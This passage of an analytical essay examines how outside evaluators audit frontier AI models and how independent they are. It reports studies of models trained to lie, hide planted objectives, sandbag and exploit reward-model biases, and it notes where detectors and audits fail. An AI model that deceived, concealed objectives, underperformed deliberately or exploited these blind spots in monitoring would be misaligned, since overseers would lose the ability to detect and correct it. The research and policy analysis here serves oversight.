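Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

where f(x) is the prediction for case x and A marks the group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that answer yes or no from five numbers, one of which is the group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. The detector saw between 4 and 100 queries with a classifier's answers and had to estimate its gap.

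Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large detector, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

Basic statistics explains most of this. An auditor who queries m cases from each group and compares the averages gets an estimate with a standard error of

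√(p₁(1 − p₁)/m + p₀(1 − p₀)/m)

where p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' rates of "yes". At worst this is 0.5 with two cases per group and 0.1 with fifty. Access does not appear in the formula, because seeing how a classifier reached one answer reveals little about its answers to cases the auditor hasn't tried. The detectors could improve on the formula by learning from other classifiers how such models tend to behave, which is probably why their size mattered.

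### Swapped answers and swapped models

Next, Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 more classifiers for this task. For each swap, they looked for a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, so that the false response would look plausible.

The experiments measured detector quality by AUROC, the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen false response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Detectors that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last internal layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05.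 More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but only for auditors who could see more than the answer.

No number of queries could replace deeper access in this experiment, because a bare "yes" reveals almost nothing about the input that produced it. The first layer is closest to the input and preserves details that later layers discard. But the value of deep access depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In an earlier version, the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite answer. The classifier tended to have low confidence on those inputs, so the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly every swap.

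A developer could give evaluators a different model from the one it sells. This would be harder to notice than swapping individual replies, because a language model's reply usually shows which question it answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests of output text lose much of their power when a provider substitutes another model for only a random share of requests. Log-probabilities help, but a provider can withhold them or serve the genuine model only when it recognises an audit. The paper describes secure hardware as the most robust solution.

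The cost of limited access is clearer for audits that detect changes in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of checking a model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. With log-probabilities, the checks cost $0.14, because each request needed only one token of output. For an auditor without log-probabilities, the two methods that used only text were less accurate and cost $146 and $332, at least a thousand times as much.

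*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) soon lowered that price with a method that finds prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, a model with a clear favourite gives the same token every time, so a small change to the model stays hidden. Near a tie, the same change can visibly alter the answers. The method needs only text, performs about as well as methods that use log-probabilities, and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. The number of queries needed to make up for limited access therefore depends on the auditor's skill as well as the model.

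### Lies by four language models

The third task is closest to the work of evaluators such as Apollo. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public data set, in which a user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true. The model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

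The experiment used four models of 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, with roughly 5,000 transcripts for each. The detector first received only the reply text, then also a summary of its log-probabilities, and then internal layers, beginning near the output. The first internal layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each later one added 0.01 or less. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

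The following scores come from the largest detectors, averaged over 64 runs. They show whether extra transcripts could replace that first internal layer.

| Model | 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and log-probabilities | Transcripts with log-probabilities needed to match one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | 0.798 | 0.883 | Between 560 and 1,000 |
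| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.932 | About 3,000 |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.915 | More than 3,000, if any number is enough |
| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | 0.855 | 0.884 | More than 3,000, if any number is enough |

An auditor without the internal layer needed about 30 times as many transcripts as one with it for Gemma, and up to ten times as many for Mistral. For Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts were too few. Extra transcripts also stop making up for the missing layer as the required score rises. With 180 transcripts and one layer, the detector for Gemma scored 0.952, which no detector of this size without internal layers reached.

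Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can trade these resources for one another, but in their results on lies, the trade worked for only two of the four models, and only for fairly weak audits. More varied data might have helped. Each model had only about 450 statements, so the largest samples mostly added more replies about the same statements, which has the same weakness as running one test scenario many times.

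The text-only detectors were also poorly equipped to check facts. They received only a compressed count of the words in each message, which gave them little basis for judging whether, for example, Bishkek is a city. Nearly every lie in these transcripts was a false answer to a simple factual question, and an auditor with an encyclopedia could have caught most of them without seeing inside the model. The experiment therefore probably overstates the value of internal access for lies that an auditor can check. It is more informative about lies that nobody can look up, such as a model's false account of its own intentions.

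### When more access made detection worse

Evaluators of frontier models rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the lies they are looking for. They have to train a detector on lies they can produce and hope that it recognises others. Goyal and colleagues tested their detectors on three unfamiliar kinds of lie without retraining. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

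In one of the new settings, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and the model lied by choosing a different answer from its usual one. For Llama, detectors with access to log-probabilities scored 0.570, while those with full internal access scored 0.492, which is no better than guessing. For Mistral, the score fell from 0.558 to 0.471. Training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 also tended to lower scores on unfamiliar lies, by an average of 0.015 to 0.028 for detectors that could see internal layers.

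The likely cause is overfitting, in which a detector learns details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere. The instruction to deceive was in the model's input but not the detector's, so the model's internal state may have contained traces of it. A detector could then succeed by recognising those traces and fail when a model lied for another reason. The summary of log-probabilities contained only eight numbers, so a detector trained on it was less able to overfit in this way.

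Deeper access did help with some unfamiliar lies. When models falsely denied knowing an answer, full access raised Qwen's score from 0.628 to 0.870 and Mistral's from 0.405 to 0.678. But part of Qwen's improvement may have come from recognising denials rather than lies, because its score was 0.624 when the researchers kept only replies in which the model denied knowledge, whether truthfully or not. An evaluator who had tested only on familiar lies would have expected nearly perfect results.

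### The search for planted objectives

In an auditing game, unlike in lie detection, the auditors don't know what kind of failure to look for, only that the model may have something wrong with it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues write that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team with only the public interface failed.

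This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but only one team had restricted access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data. A later experiment suggests that the data mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that earlier tools for reading a model's internals had helped auditors win mainly by leading them to the training documents that caused the behaviour. When Anthropic repeated the game without those documents, auditors with the older tools won less than 3% of the time. With the paper's new tool, which translates a model's activations into text, they won between 12% and 15% of the time, so they usually failed even with access to the model's internals. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

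AuditBench tests many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, none of which used access to the model's internals. These tools had a second model write many varied prompts, and they let the agent write the beginning of a reply or have the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

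Tools that used the models' internals did worse overall, and one that steered models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases a tool found the right clue but the agent didn't use it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same access. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

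In AuditBench, permission to write the start of a reply or bypass the chat format was more useful than access to activations, though it reveals much less. A laboratory has to grant an evaluator this permission, and a customer may be able to do neither, so these results do not show that the public interface is enough.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that requires much deeper access. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small set of extra weights that makes a copy describe its own behaviour. With these weights attached, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. The paper reports 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for theirs, so the advantage may be only about one percentage point. On a replica of the model from the 2025 game, the method revealed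 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 for the unmodified model, but it never revealed the objective behind them.

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the agent could never be wrong to suspect one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. A team on the evaluators' side had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming. After 160 person-hours of work with prompts, transcripts and activations, it classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, which was still worse than chance. Retraining did restore the full abilities of every underperforming model, so it could help an evaluator measure what a model can do even when it doesn't reveal whether the model was underperforming deliberately.

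### From toy models to negotiations

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation experiments had fewer than 900 parameters each. The fairness result should still apply to much larger models, because it depends mainly on how averages work. An evaluator measuring how often a frontier model refuses one group's requests, or fails in a particular scenario, also needs many varied queries more than it needs activations. The exact numbers for manipulation will not apply to language models, because their replies contain far more information than a yes or no.

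Results from planted objectives are harder to interpret. Researchers usually create these objectives with a short burst of extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues say may leave clearer internal traces than a behaviour that emerges gradually. That would make internal tools look better than they are. But the models in these games were also trained directly to hide their objectives, and a real model that reasons about its plans might reveal more in its chain of thought. The games therefore can't provide a realistic success rate for audits of frontier models. They are better evidence that a skilled team with deep access can still miss a serious problem.

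Work on Anthropic's models gives a more direct reason to ask for activations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, but Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text found signs of suspicion 16% of the time. It found them on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The translations can be wrong, so these percentages are uncertain, but auditors could not have obtained them by running more queries.

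In negotiations, an evaluator should therefore tie each request to a claim. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing together for each purpose. If a laboratory refuses to share activations but offers a larger query budget, the evaluator can accept when it is measuring how often something visible in the outputs occurs. It should refuse, or narrow its conclusions, when it has to establish whether the outputs are genuine or what the model left out.

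A laboratory could also compromise on activations by calculating summaries on its own machines and sharing only those. The lie detectors used only such summaries, which the researchers made by averaging each layer over the reply and compressing it to 256 numbers. When they gave a simple statistical model the uncompressed version of the layer nearest the output, it scored between 0.994 and 1.000 for the four language models, compared with 0.971 to 0.997 for the compressed version. The study did not test how much a competitor could learn from the summaries.

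Neither side can know the right exchange rate in advance, and a rate measured on an open model may be badly wrong for a closed one. A short trial would help. An evaluator could study a few hundred transcripts with deep access and check whether its conclusions differ from those it would reach from the text alone. The trial would need to include unfamiliar kinds of failure, or it could overstate how useful deep access is. An evaluator searching for an unknown objective might do better to ask for training records before activations, since auditors in the repeated game rarely succeeded without training records.

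## Who controls the findings

A laboratory that gives an evaluator good access still keeps some control over what the evaluator publishes. Contracts usually let the laboratory read a report in advance and remove confidential material. The laboratory also decides who will test its next model, so an evaluator may have a reason to soften an embarrassing result even when it has a clear legal right to publish it.

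### What a damaging finding costs the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has found something embarrassing and can either report it in full or tone it down. Let F be the fees it expects from the laboratory in future, and A the value of future access, including free tokens. A full report lowers the chance that the laboratory continues the relationship by Δq. If the evaluator softens the finding instead, outsiders discover this with probability d, and the evaluator then loses R in donations, clients and standing. An evaluator that cared only about its own interests would soften the finding when

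Δq(F + A) > dR

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator's fees and access are worth $3 million each, and a full report lowers the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of $1.2 million. Softening the report carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the evaluator $10 million. The expected loss from softening is therefore $1 million, less than that from a full report. If the evaluator refuses fees, it risks losing only its access, so the expected loss from a full report falls to $600,000 and softening no longer pays.

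Refusing payment can therefore matter a good deal, but it doesn't change A, the value of access. A may even be larger for a non-profit, because donors support it partly for its access. If access is worth $6 million to an unpaid evaluator, candour again costs $1.2 million. Refusing payment also doesn't change d, the chance of exposure. If confidentiality cuts d to 5%, softening the findings costs $500,000, so it pays even for the unpaid evaluator whose access is worth only $3 million.

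An evaluator can soften its findings without lying by calling a result preliminary, leaving an awkward test out of the scope or accepting a redaction without arguing, and outsiders would rarely notice. The same incentives apply when it decides how hard to look for problems, since a missed problem harms its reputation only if the problem later comes to light.

For a company with shareholders, F can include what a buyer would pay for it. According to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire. Goodfire turned the idea down, but an offer of that size would outweigh almost any reputational loss.

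Laboratories have reputations to protect too, and one that dropped a respected evaluator just after a bad report would look as if it had something to hide, which keeps Δq down. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that Δq has been small so far. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's.

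METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November alongside its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The timing was delicate because Anthropic was preparing a stock market debut that could be the largest ever (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

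These cases are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a finding that would badly hurt the company's business. Investors may regard faster progress as good news, and in both reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. A conclusion that Anthropic should withhold a model would be a harder test for both organisations.

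The calculation also leaves out the laboratory's choice of evaluator. If some evaluators are stricter than others, a laboratory can pick the lenient ones and get reassuring reports even if every evaluator is honest.

### What a laboratory can approve, delay or remove

OpenAI has control over the pilot before work begins, because it must approve every Transluce employee who joins. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would screen people who are about to handle its unreleased models, but a company could also treat a researcher's past criticism as a conflict of interest, so it matters how OpenAI uses this power.

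Companies usually see the report before the public does, which lets them correct factual errors and catch details that would help an attacker. It also gives them time to fix their own documents before the criticism appears. Anthropic was expected to revise its February risk report after METR's comments, so METR published one review of the original and another that took the expected changes into account. METR recommended the first to readers, who could see what it had objected to.

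OpenAI can also ask for a delay, since the protocols in its November announcement provide for disclosure periods before publication. Security researchers accept similar periods so that a company can fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. That reasoning works well for a jailbreak but less well for a finding that a model deceives its developers, because few outsiders could exploit that finding. Laboratories also replace their models so quickly that a long delay could make the finding obsolete.

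The biggest differences between the agreements concern what the company can remove and what the evaluator can say about it.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
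| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Further limits | None on its highest-level conclusions in November | Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
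| Recourse | Telling the public that a redaction mattered | Telling the public about redactions and refused confirmations | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic says its other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have more limited rights to publish.

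Apollo Research has the best wording on redactions. A ban on redacting results just because they are unfavourable would be hard to enforce, since a company can nearly always find something confidential in the evidence. Apollo can, however, explain how much weaker its published case is than the one it saw. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

The most worrying restriction is in Transluce's agreement, which bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models, such as the one behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee but not the public. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding what its next product can do, but a ban that covered a model's abilities and not its misbehaviour, or that ended when the model was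 released, would protect most of that interest while withholding less from the public.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has had the power to delay OpenAI's releases since 2024, so a finding that is never published could still stop a launch. The strength of this safeguard depends on the committee's independence. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. One of them is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who became the committee's chair in 2024. As chair, he is best placed to hear an appeal, and he has fewer divided duties than most of the other directors.

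### A public verdict on private evidence

Redactions used to matter less. OpenAI's review of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 led to the removal of details of a checklist about the company's assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation on the forum LessWrong, said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions. In March 2026, METR saw the full version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

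By November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

This results partly from better access. An evaluator with access only to a public model can publish nearly everything it sees, while one that reads training records will base more of its conclusions on material competitors would want. Deeper access can therefore make an evaluator's judgement more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

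The November reports also show that an outsider working under these terms can reveal what a company's public statement left out. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but omitted the uncertainty. Without METR, outsiders would probably not have learned of the difference.

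Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the rest. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it. In an established field, readers can give weight to an expert's verdict without seeing the reasoning, because other experts know which methods the expert used. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that research on loss of control has no such settled methods. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and their training may have taught models to do well on the benchmarks that measure alignment. If this is right, private verdicts cannot produce good safety standards, because other researchers cannot check them for mistakes.

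Her argument is stronger for some kinds of evidence than others. A company can reasonably hide how it made training more efficient, but it could often publish a rate of misbehaviour or a survey question without helping a rival. A useful rule would therefore require the company to offer a less precise version of anything it removes, such as a range instead of an exact number. The evaluator could then state whether the substitute supports the same conclusion.

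### Employees who talk to evaluators

Some evidence exists only in the memories of staff. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish information from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, say from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

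The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating office gossip. NPR reports that OpenAI describes the procedure as a way for assessors to obtain statements about what they have learned informally. But the rule also gives the company a say over testimony about its own conduct. A published refusal could endanger the source, because Apollo can talk freely only with people on an approved list, and managers who know what Apollo asked them to confirm could probably guess who raised it.

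Employees have had reason to be careful about sharing information with outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the end of September 2026, two days after its president signed the White House Accord on working with such evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, and press reports said they had allegedly shared it with evaluators.

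The researchers deny this, saying they do not believe they ever dealt with outside parties beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because an IT error gave her access to it, and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, set out both positions and side firmly with the researchers. Turner, Scorah and Koch support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but they note that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing evidence for it.

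OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot disclose, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the effect on other employees is the same either way. An employee considering whether to tell an evaluator about a problem now knows that OpenAI dismissed a colleague whose job included talking to evaluators, and that the two sides disagree about what that job allowed. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing any secrets by publishing a list of what staff may tell evaluators.

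### Shared funders, former colleagues and families

Contracts cannot address every influence on an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the best-known evaluators belong to the same social and financial network as the laboratories. In his account, wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three kinds of organisation. He traces one person's career from OpenAI, through a university research centre and a charitable funder, to the head of Guidelight, a group that works on AI standards. He also points to Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former METR executive who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

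Much of this network grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has given heavily to work on AI risk. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) traces one branch of it. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors hold shares in Anthropic, supported the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly ended its direct connection with Coefficient, but it received a grant from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that the donors meant the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. METR's ban on gifts from laboratory employees would not by itself exclude money from a laboratory's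 investors.

Some investigators and evaluators also have personal ties to AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation on September 9, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, according to Curi. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts lab employees. Gyges compares the situation with accounting, where auditors would normally have to withdraw from an audit of someone they had lived with or dated.

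Evaluators and laboratories have several answers. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing of the investigators' last visit to OpenAI, in mid-August, supports this, but boards usually discuss an appointment for some time before announcing it. METR also takes no money from the laboratories. People in the industry reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, in which former laboratory employees are often best able to test a frontier model.

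This last reply is largely true. An outsider with no friends in the field might miss reward hacking that an experienced researcher would spot at once. The large consultancies have fewer personal ties to the laboratories, but some have commercial ties, which are at least as serious. Still, although a shortage of experts explains why evaluators hire from laboratories, it does not explain why someone with a close family connection should lead a particular investigation. METR is probably large enough to have given someone else that role, or to have had an unconnected expert review the conclusions.

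Conflict policies can help if outsiders can see how they are applied. METR asks its staff to write down each potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field with an analogy to oil companies whose investors fund the charities that pay for pollution inspectors. The test is good, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts in public, which would be a cheap way to learn whether outsiders agree with METR's answers.

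Anthropic has a stricter rule on paper, which is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, as an organisation, easily meets the equity condition. It is less clear whether METR meets the condition on dependence, because it uses Anthropic's free tokens, equipment and office space. Apollo has a different problem at OpenAI. The two have published joint research on training models not to scheme, and Apollo's pilot now covers whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers. That experience should help Apollo's team find problems faster, but it may also make the team less ready to doubt methods it helped to test.

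None of the critics has shown that a personal or financial tie changed a finding. Bak-Coleman is concerned with public trust as much as actual bias. He used AI extensively to draw his map of the connections and says the map is incomplete. The ties could also bias evaluators in the opposite direction. Funders and staff who believe that AI may destroy humanity have reason to expect alarming results, and an evaluator who shared their fears might interpret ambiguous evidence as more alarming than it is. Publishing more of the evidence would help with either bias.

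### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions under which an outside evaluator should work. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, SecureBio has adopted it in its principles, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. No laboratory has to meet the standard. It is most useful for disclosure, because two evaluations are easier to compare when both describe their access, independence and limits in the same terms.

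The forum's letter of September 18 goes further and specifically addresses embedded evaluators. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The heads of Transluce and FAR.AI also signed, so suppliers were backing rules that would exclude some of their competitors. Even so, the conditions are reasonable and fairly easy to compare with the agreements that followed.

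The arrangements do quite well on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators that are not owned or governed by a laboratory, have no other significant business with one, and accept no payment tied to their findings. METR and Transluce meet all these conditions. Apollo does too, as long as OpenAI does not become a significant customer for its monitoring product. Goodfire is harder to classify because its main audience is OpenAI's own research staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each chosen several evaluators with different expertise, in line with the letter's recommendation.

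The redaction terms fall short of the letter's, which would let a company remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and would limit how long the process can take. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is almost as broad. Anthropic's actual redactions may well have fitted the letter's exception for intellectual property, but the contract did not require them to, and METR could not have objected on the grounds that they didn't.

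Transluce has editorial control of its report, as the letter requires, though the ban on internal-only results keeps a whole subject out of it. Its direct route to the Safety and Security Committee meets the condition that evaluators can speak to a company's board without a filter. None of the OpenAI arrangements gives evaluators the access of a highly privileged employee, though METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer. Apollo's approved list also conflicts with the demand for candid one-on-one conversations.

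The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Donations give METR and Transluce some of this protection, but Anthropic can still end METR's access at any time, as Gyges stresses. The condition covers only evaluators, not employees who speak to them, which looks like a serious omission given the dismissals at OpenAI less than two weeks later.

### Pollution auditors and credit ratings

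Other industries have more experience with inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator for two years to test a different system on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

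About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers did backchecks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they inspected then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character.

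Under random assignment and central payment, an honest auditor no longer lost a customer, so the cost of candour in the earlier calculation fell almost to zero. The backchecks raised d, the chance of exposure. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the source of payment.

Credit ratings give better evidence on how the source of payment affects findings. Investors originally paid rating agencies to assess how risky bonds were. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid it, but the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers. Its ratings rose only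 for bonds that would bring in high fees or had weak credit, where it had the most incentive to give a higher rating.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This record supports METR's decision to refuse fees. It is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's promise to pay assessors regardless of their findings, because bond issuers did not formally pay for a particular rating either, and the prospect of future business still put pressure on the rating agencies.

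These comparisons have limits. Pollution auditors took measurements that a second team could repeat the next day, compared them with a legal limit, and reported to a regulator that could punish the plant. Evaluators of frontier models have no agreed way to measure a tendency to scheme, and in most cases they don't report to a regulator. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had enough for hundreds of plants, but only a few organisations can test for scheming.

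Evaluators also get weaker feedback on their mistakes than bond analysts do. Investors eventually learned which bonds had defaulted, though many learned too late. If an evaluator misses a risk that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, most likely nothing will happen and its reputation will survive. A sense of mission may compensate for some of this, because many people at METR or SecureBio took the job out of worry about these risks, while few pollution auditors or bond analysts chose theirs for a similar reason.

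Backchecks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy without a regulator. A laboratory could give a second evaluator a random sample of the first evaluator's transcripts, let both publish their counts of misbehaviour, and agree in advance not to choose the sample itself. The second evaluator could notice obvious cases that the first had missed, even without knowing the true rate of scheming. But the laboratory would still control whether the check took place, because the second evaluator would need its permission to see the transcripts.

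## What an assessment costs and how many can be done

Having a second evaluator check the first one's transcripts would require more staff, and the field is already short of them. No evaluator has published a full budget for a single assessment, but job adverts, incident reports and a few disclosures allow a rough estimate. Apollo's record of past work indicates how many assessments one firm completes in a year.

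### Staff

METR advertised a general research job in March 2026 at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, according to a copy of its job listing, *Member of Technical Staff*. Another METR listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, offers the same range, rounded to the nearest thousand, for people who run models on tasks, check the results and write them up.

Specialists can cost more. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes a job working inside laboratories, partly to investigate incidents. The advertised pay is $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a security writer's hostile commentary on the advert. METR (2026) is also offering $285,548 to $428,581 for a cloud engineer with at least eight years' experience to manage systems that run many thousands of containers (sealed-off software environments) at once.

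These are base salaries. METR also offers health insurance, catered lunch and dinner, and matching retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary, according to its *Careers* page. It had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. If all 35 earned the minimum in the research advert, base salaries would total about $10 million a year. Some operations staff probably earn less than that minimum, and many researchers earn more.

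### Tasks and human comparison runs

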